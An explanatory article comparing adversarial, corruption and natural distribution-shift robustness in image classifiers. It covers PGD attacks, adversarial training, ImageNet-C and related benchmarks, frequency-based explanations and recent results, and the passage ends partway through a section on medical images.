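# Adversarial robustness compared with corruption and distribution-shift robustness in pretrained models

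## What do the different kinds of robustness mean, and how is each tested?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data. Adversarial robustness is accuracy when someone alters each input, within a fixed limit, to make the model fail. Corruption robustness is average accuracy on inputs degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather or compression, chosen without regard to the model. Robustness to natural distribution shift is accuracy on real, unmodified examples collected in a different way or place from the training data.

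Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture as a grid of numbers and return one label from a fixed list. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes. It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and researchers use the validation images as a test set. A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on the unmodified validation images.

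### One photograph under three tests

Take an ImageNet photograph of a banana that a classifier labels correctly.

In an adversarial test, an attacker who has the network's weights computes a small change to every pixel value in a photograph of, say, a banana. The change might be limited to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. A person still sees the same banana, but the classifier returns a different label. The attacker computes the change for that photograph and that network, and would have to compute a new one for a different photograph or network.

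In a corruption test, a program might add fog to a photograph of a banana. The fog is visible, but most people can still recognize the banana. The program doesn't use the classifier, so every model tested receives the same foggy picture.

A test of natural shift uses new, unedited photographs of the same kinds of object. For example, a new photograph might show a different banana end-on, on a bathroom floor in another house. It shares only a label with earlier banana photographs, so there is no original from which to measure the size of the change.

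### The three quantities

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which the ordinary test images come. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is an error rate, and accuracy is one minus that rate. The three error rates are:

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

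$$\text{corruption:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(c(x))\ne y\}\big]$$

$$\text{natural shift:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget, $C$ a fixed set of corruptions, and $\mathcal{D}'$ a second source of images.

The attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing the model, and the image counts as an error if any $\delta$ succeeds. A benchmark's designer chooses $C$ beforehand, and the score is an average over it. With $\mathcal{D}'$, the difference comes from how people took, found and filtered the images, not from a change someone chose, and the score is again an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a similar distinction between average-case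 and worst-case performance. However, their adversarial formula places the search for $\delta$ outside the average over images. Read literally, it describes a weaker attacker, who must find one $\delta$ that works for all images together. The form above, with a new $\delta$ for each image, is what Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call robust error.

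Adversarial error can never be lower than clean error, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged ($\delta=0$). Error under corruption or distribution shift has no such lower bound. For example, a second set of photographs could be easier to classify than ImageNet.

A network that tolerates a lot of random noise can still fail on small deliberate changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Around a typical image, the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is far away in almost every random direction, so random noise needs very large variance to cross it. But the boundary is very close in a few directions, which attackers search for and random noise almost never finds.

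### Norms and budgets

A budget means nothing until one states the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The general form is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_k|\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the image. With $p=1$ it adds up the absolute changes. With $p=2$ it gives the ordinary straight-line distance, and as $p$ goes to infinity only the largest single change counts. The set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of the original is an $\ell_p$ ball.

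*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 75 for $\ell_1$, which it describes as standard, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change all of them, each by about 1.6% of the full range. The $\ell_2$ attacker may change four values from 0 to 1, or all of them by about 0.005. The $\ell_1$ attacker may change 75 values from 0 to 1, which tends to produce a few altered specks. The largest allowed $\ell_\infty$ change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.1, three times the $\ell_2$ budget, and an $\ell_1$ norm of roughly 2,360, more than thirty times the $\ell_1$ budget. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so a robust accuracy can't be interpreted without its norm and budget.

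Some researchers instead look for the smallest input change that alters the predicted label, and report a distance rather than an accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat both approaches as cases of the same optimisation problem.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The error in the adversarial formula jumps between 0 and 1 and offers no slope to follow. Attackers therefore work with the loss $L$, a smooth quantity that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs as follows:

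1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the banana photograph.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection. Also keep all values within the range of a valid image.
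5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then read off the predicted label.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is $\varepsilon$.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation in the ball because the loss has many separate peaks there, and the method climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is evidence, but not proof, that the ball contains nothing worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes,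 a network they had trained to resist attack reached 87.3% clean accuracy. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and how close it comes depends on the strength of the attack.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss; adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the average of the worst loss in each ball:

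$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates are in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the method is justified by the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that fine-tuning with ten attack steps takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The network must also be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for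 every image.

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error plus boundary error, which is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. In their toy example, the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

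Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's full list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The loss term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term penalises predictions that change inside the ball, whether or not they are correct, so it can use unlabelled images. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the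 loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task.

### The standard test sets

For corruption the standard set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 corruption types in four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
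| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five levels of severity, so there are 75 degraded versions of every photograph. The fog pattern is different for each image. Researchers may train on other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these, because the aim is to measure how well a model performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

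For each corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. This mCE means that its errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it mislabelled 76.7% of the corrupted images. Much of that advantage came from being the better classifier overall. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Later work often drops the AlexNet ratio. For example, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, a count that matches the original 15 plus the four extra types that Hendrycks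 and Dietterich supplied for development. Although Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition weights corruptions by how often they occur in the world, their benchmark weights all 15 equally, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression.

For natural shift there are several sets, each with its own $\mathcal{D}'$:

- ImageNetV2 is a repeat of the original collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new images from the same website and period with the same labelling instructions, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.
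- ObjectNet consists of 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint set at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, report a drop of 40–45% on the 113 classes that it shares with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, measured a ResNet-50 error of 63.9% on it, against 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes.
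- ImageNet-Sketch holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected through image searches and cleaned by hand.
- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers had got wrong.

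The size of these drops is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the ImageNetV2 drop shrinks to about 3.6% after correction for a statistical bias in how the dataset's makers selected the images. Recht and colleagues themselves recovered almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that Barbu and colleagues should have cropped images to the object instead of running recognition models on whole cluttered scenes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, accept that ObjectNet may have labelling problems but note that a substantial drop remains after correction.

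ImageNet-A doesn't fit neatly into the three-way division. Its pictures are real, and its creators estimate human accuracy at about 90%, but they chose pictures that a particular network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 made the final selection. A ResNet-50 is therefore bound to score low, so results for other networks are more informative. A DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, got only about 2% right. Taori and colleagues also include a test that combines real images with worst-case scoring. It uses the model's worst prediction across a video frame and its near neighbours, up to ten on either side. Whether a change is natural is thus a separate question from whether the score is a worst case, although the common benchmarks tend to link the two.

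### Pretrained models and their adaptation

Training a large network from random weights takes more labelled images than most users have, so they start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to their own task. Such a model has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which turns features into labels. The user replaces the final layer, then either updates all the weights on the new data (full fine-tuning) or freezes the backbone and trains only the new layer (linear probing).

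Zero-shot classification involves no training on the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between the encodings of the $N$ matching pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. To classify the banana, a user encodes the names or short descriptions of the candidate classes and picks the text whose encoding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

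Adaptation can change a model's robustness. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet data, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven natural distribution shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. The researchers could not explain why. Raw accuracy reflects both robustness and general skill, so Taori and colleagues prefer to measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts.

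Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as outside $\mathcal{D}$. A sketch is plainly out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet, but it may not be for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Radford and colleagues suspected that CLIP avoids the problem of distribution shift more than it solves it, because its training data is varied enough to include images similar to nearly anything it is tested on. As evidence, they reported that CLIP labelled only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a linear classifier working on raw pixels, and that its training data contained almost nothing like those digits.

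Comparing the kinds of robustness matters in practice because pretrained models are reused. Someone who downloads a backbone inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its pretraining, usually before knowing whether the finished system will face attacks, images taken through a dirty lens, or data from an unfamiliar country. The published robustness figures may cover only one of these. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP models were clearly more robust than standard ImageNet models under natural shifts, but generally not on its other robustness tests.

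## Does resistance to attacks bring resistance to noise, blur and fog?

Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it better on noise and some kinds of blur, but worse on fog and low contrast. Whether its average accuracy across corruptions rises or falls depends on the perturbation budget used in training and on which corruptions are included. Nearly all the networks in the experiments below learned a single task from scratch, so the results show the effect of adversarial training without pretraining.

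### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that failures under attack and failures in random noise have the same cause. If a network misclassifies even a few copies of an image with heavy random noise added, it probably also misclassifies some image very close to the clean one.

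The argument starts from a simple case. Take an image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. Suppose that the decision boundary near $x_0$ is a flat plane at distance $d$, and that every point beyond it is an error. Let $w$ be the direction, of length 1, that leads straight from the image to the plane. A noise vector $\eta$ causes an error exactly when it carries the image further than $d$ in that direction, that is, when $w\cdot\eta>d$. The quantity $w\cdot\eta$ is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise is therefore

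$$\mu=P(w\cdot\eta>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$.

Suppose the network errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the boundary is about $2.33\sigma$, or 0.23, away. A typical noise vector has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 39$ for a 224 by 224 colour image. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step.

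This gap comes from the number of dimensions. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, its typical length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

The formula also shows that lowering the error rate in noise moves the boundary only slightly. Cutting the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ from 1% to one in a billion increases $d$ only from 0.23 to 0.60. Even in very heavy noise ($\sigma=0.6$), Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error is more than 5 away.

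### What the argument assumes, and how well it holds

The derivation assumes that noise never changes the correct label and that the boundary is flat over the distances involved. A real network's boundary is curved, so Ford and colleagues add a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that holds for an error region of any shape. If the error rate in noise, $\mu$, is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. However, the theorem concerns the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. A network could in principle be correct everywhere in a wide ball around the clean image and still make errors further out, where the noisy copies lie.

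To compare real networks with the flat case, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time on each CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied. Training on noisy images and adversarial training both increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

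The formula gives the right scale more reliably than the right distance for a particular image. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

One MNIST network is an exception to the pattern. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small $\ell_\infty$ changes, but it was only 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier researchers had noticed that such a network can learn to convert each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes to every pixel but doesn't make the network tolerant of noise in general.

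Ford and colleagues also tested published defences that had appeared to work only because they hid the gradients that attackers rely on. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about them.

Gaussian noise is only one of the standard corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network averaged 80.9% accuracy on this benchmark, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary one. A network trained on moderate noise averaged 81.2%, but one trained on noise of up to $\sigma=0.4$ averaged only 74.7%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on some corruptions, from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe loss of contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog. The argument linking noise to nearby errors does not explain these losses.

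### Why fog and contrast go the other way

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for the reason in spatial frequency. One can write any image as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up fine detail such as edges and texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share in the high frequencies than natural images do. Many blurs mainly remove high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the low ones.

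Networks can classify images using either low-frequency or high-frequency information. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images, accuracy exceeded 30% on images that looked like simple blobs of colour and reached 50% on images with only high-frequency detail, which people can hardly see. They hypothesised that adversarial training and noise training lead a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on low frequencies, which makes it more robust to damage to the detail but less robust to damage to the low frequencies.

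They tested this by measuring a network's sensitivity to one wave at a time:

1. Choose a wave with a particular frequency and direction, and scale it to a fixed $\ell_2$ length (4 for CIFAR-10, 15.7 for ImageNet).
2. Add the wave to every test image, with a random sign in each colour channel.
3. Record the error rate.
4. Repeat with other waves, and plot the error rates as a heat map with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

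The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. In a related test, Yin and colleagues added random noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

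The table gives their percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment trains models on images altered by a learned mixture of transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
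| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

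Adversarial training helped a great deal on noise, pixelation and glass blur but made almost no difference on defocus or motion blur. Its overall effect depends on how the results are averaged. Mean accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, but mean corruption error, calculated here relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, worsened from 100 to 108. In the second measure, the rise in fog error from 10% to 27% (a ratio of 2.7) outweighs the fall in shot noise error from 32% to 17% (a ratio of about 0.5).

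Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness to corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images have so much of their content at low frequencies.

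The adversarial changes PGD produced were spread across all frequencies against the ordinary network and were mostly low-frequency against the adversarially trained one. So filtering out fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, is a poor defence, because an attacker can find errors at other frequencies.

Later work found the same pattern without using attacks, which supports the frequency account. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, penalised abrupt variation in the output of a network's first layer. They combined this penalty with AugMix, a training method that blends several randomly distorted copies of each image. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding the penalty lowered average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. It reduced error on all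 the high-frequency corruptions and increased it on fog, contrast and brightness.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Saikia and colleagues trained a second network with contrast changes for low-frequency corruptions, and averaged its predictions with those of a high-frequency specialist. The combination did better on both clean and corrupted images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) used a single network and added waves of all frequencies to the distortions in AugMix. Error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%, while clean error barely changed. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class equivalent, the only substantial losses were on contrast and impulse noise. AutoAugment had likewise improved robustness to fog and contrast changes as well as to most kinds of noise and blur. Training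 on varied distortions therefore seems to avoid much of the loss that comes with a single kind of small perturbation.

### The size of the training budget

By 2021, many researchers had concluded that adversarial training either doesn't improve robustness to common corruptions or reduces it. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had used published robust models, whose perturbation budgets were suited to attacks, and had never tuned the budget for corruptions.

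Changing the attack budget used in training changed the result. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but training at 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. Clean accuracy at 1/255 was 93.3%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the best budget was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. The next table shows accuracy on several corruptions, in per cent, at different $\ell_2$ budgets.

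| Corruption | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
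| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

As the budget grows, average accuracy on corrupted images rises and then falls, so the network most resistant to corruption is not the one most resistant to attacks. Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of clean accuracy at larger budgets, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. The best budget also varies by corruption, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. Accuracy on fog and contrast gets worse at every budget, even 0.01. Careful tuning therefore reduces the trade-off that Yin and colleagues described but doesn't remove it.

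Most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C move an image at least ten times as far as the best $\ell_2$ budget, so it is surprising that training on such small attacks helps at all. Kireev and colleagues think the mechanism resembles the one Ford and colleagues describe, in which moving the nearest part of the decision boundary away from an image also increases the boundary's average distance from it.

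They also found a reason why training on random noise can work less well. In high dimensions, noise with a fixed $\sigma$ almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so training on it reduces the average loss on a thin shell around each image but doesn't guarantee low loss inside the shell. When they trained a network only on noisy images with $\sigma=0.05$, its loss was lowest near that noise level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training, which searches the whole ball, didn't have this problem. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch largely fixed it and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. The best $\ell_2$ adversarial training reached 83.4%, although the comparison includes Gaussian noise as one of the test corruptions.

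The benefit was much smaller on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, tuned $\ell_2$ adversarial training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix reached 52.3% without any attacks, and 59.3% with an extra term that rewards consistent predictions across distorted copies of an image. Kireev and colleagues also attacked the network's internal layers as well as its input, which gave 48.8% alone and 61.1% when combined with the stronger form of AugMix. On these images, small attacks can add to the benefit of varied distortions but are a weak substitute for them.

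The perturbation budget does not explain every disagreement between studies. At the usual budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network in Ford and colleagues' study gained more than four points on CIFAR-10-C, while Kireev and colleagues' network lost almost one. Kireev and colleagues point to their smaller network and different training settings.

### Are the two properties independent?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent. They sorted part of ImageNet into five broad classes, such as dogs and fish, and trained ResNet-18 networks on it with and without adversarial training. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. The normally trained network averaged 0.85 over ten common perturbations, and the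 four adversarially trained networks each averaged 0.84 or 0.85.

But the equal averages hide large changes in opposite directions. The PGD-trained network's score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 on shifted images. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern, so the results fit a trade-off better than independence. Researchers would need to test many networks to establish whether the two scores vary together, as later studies of fine-tuned models did.

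The choice of perturbations explains much of the difference from the other studies. Laugros and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise protects against other kinds, and that the same is true of blur, so they kept only one noise and one blur to avoid duplicates. They dropped JPEG compression because it did little harm, and included rotations, shifts, flips and obstructions. The standard benchmark has no rotations or shifts, and nearly half of its corruptions are noise or blur. Laugros and colleagues' scores can be reweighted to roughly resemble the benchmark by counting noise three times, blur four times, and contrast and brightness once each. The ordinary network then averages 0.82 and the PGD-trained network 0.91.

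Their training attacks were also large by Kireev and colleagues' standards. The budget varied at random from about 1 to 13 brightness steps, and its average was seven times the best $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy.

There is stronger evidence for independence in the other direction, that resistance to corruptions does not bring resistance to attacks. The network trained on all ten perturbations averaged 0.97 on them, but it scored 0.01 against PGD when the attacker had its weights. Under the same attack, the ordinary network scored 0.00 and the PGD-trained one scored 0.42. However, Ford and colleagues had found that training on noise moderately improves resistance to attack.

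The flat-boundary formula suggests that these findings are compatible. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, single-step attacks with the budgets of Laugros and colleagues have $\ell_2$ lengths of roughly 2 to 19. Even an error rate of one in a billion at $\sigma=0.1$ would put the boundary only 0.60 from the image. Noise training can move the boundary measurably and still leave it well within the range of these attacks.

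### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons confirm that a higher score against attacks doesn't guarantee a higher score on corruptions. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen existing forms of adversarial training and three of their own on CIFAR-10-C, at what they describe as the highest severity. Their method trains separate copies of a network, for example one on clean images and one on attacked images, and periodically averages the copies' weights. The table shows some of their ResNet-18 results, in per cent. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

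| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.3 | 44.4 | 75.2 |
| TRADES, with a low weight on robustness | 87.9 | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| SCORE | 87.7 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| MSD, trained against several norms | 82.9 | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| RMC, trained against several norms | 82.0 | 48.3 | 53.9 |
| Weight averaging, clean and $\ell_\infty$ copies | 89.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
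| Weight averaging, clean, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ copies | 88.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 |

RMC has the highest robust accuracy but scores 21 points below standard adversarial training on corruptions. SCORE does almost as well as standard adversarial training on corruptions, despite having the lowest robust accuracy. Apart from three multi-norm methods with very low corruption scores, networks with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on corruptions, which fits Kireev and colleagues' explanation.

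Those very low scores may not be fully reliable. On a companion test of gradually changing images, MSD scored 48% with a ResNet-18 and 86% with a larger network, a jump so large that the evaluation itself may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues also didn't test an ordinarily trained network, so we can use their results to rank forms of adversarial training, but not to tell whether any of them beats ordinary training on corruptions.

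In medical images, adversarial training has produced much larger gains. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) studied five classification tasks, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. It distinguishes robust features, which still indicate the correct class after a small attack, from nonrobust features, which help predict the class but can indicate a different one after a tiny change.

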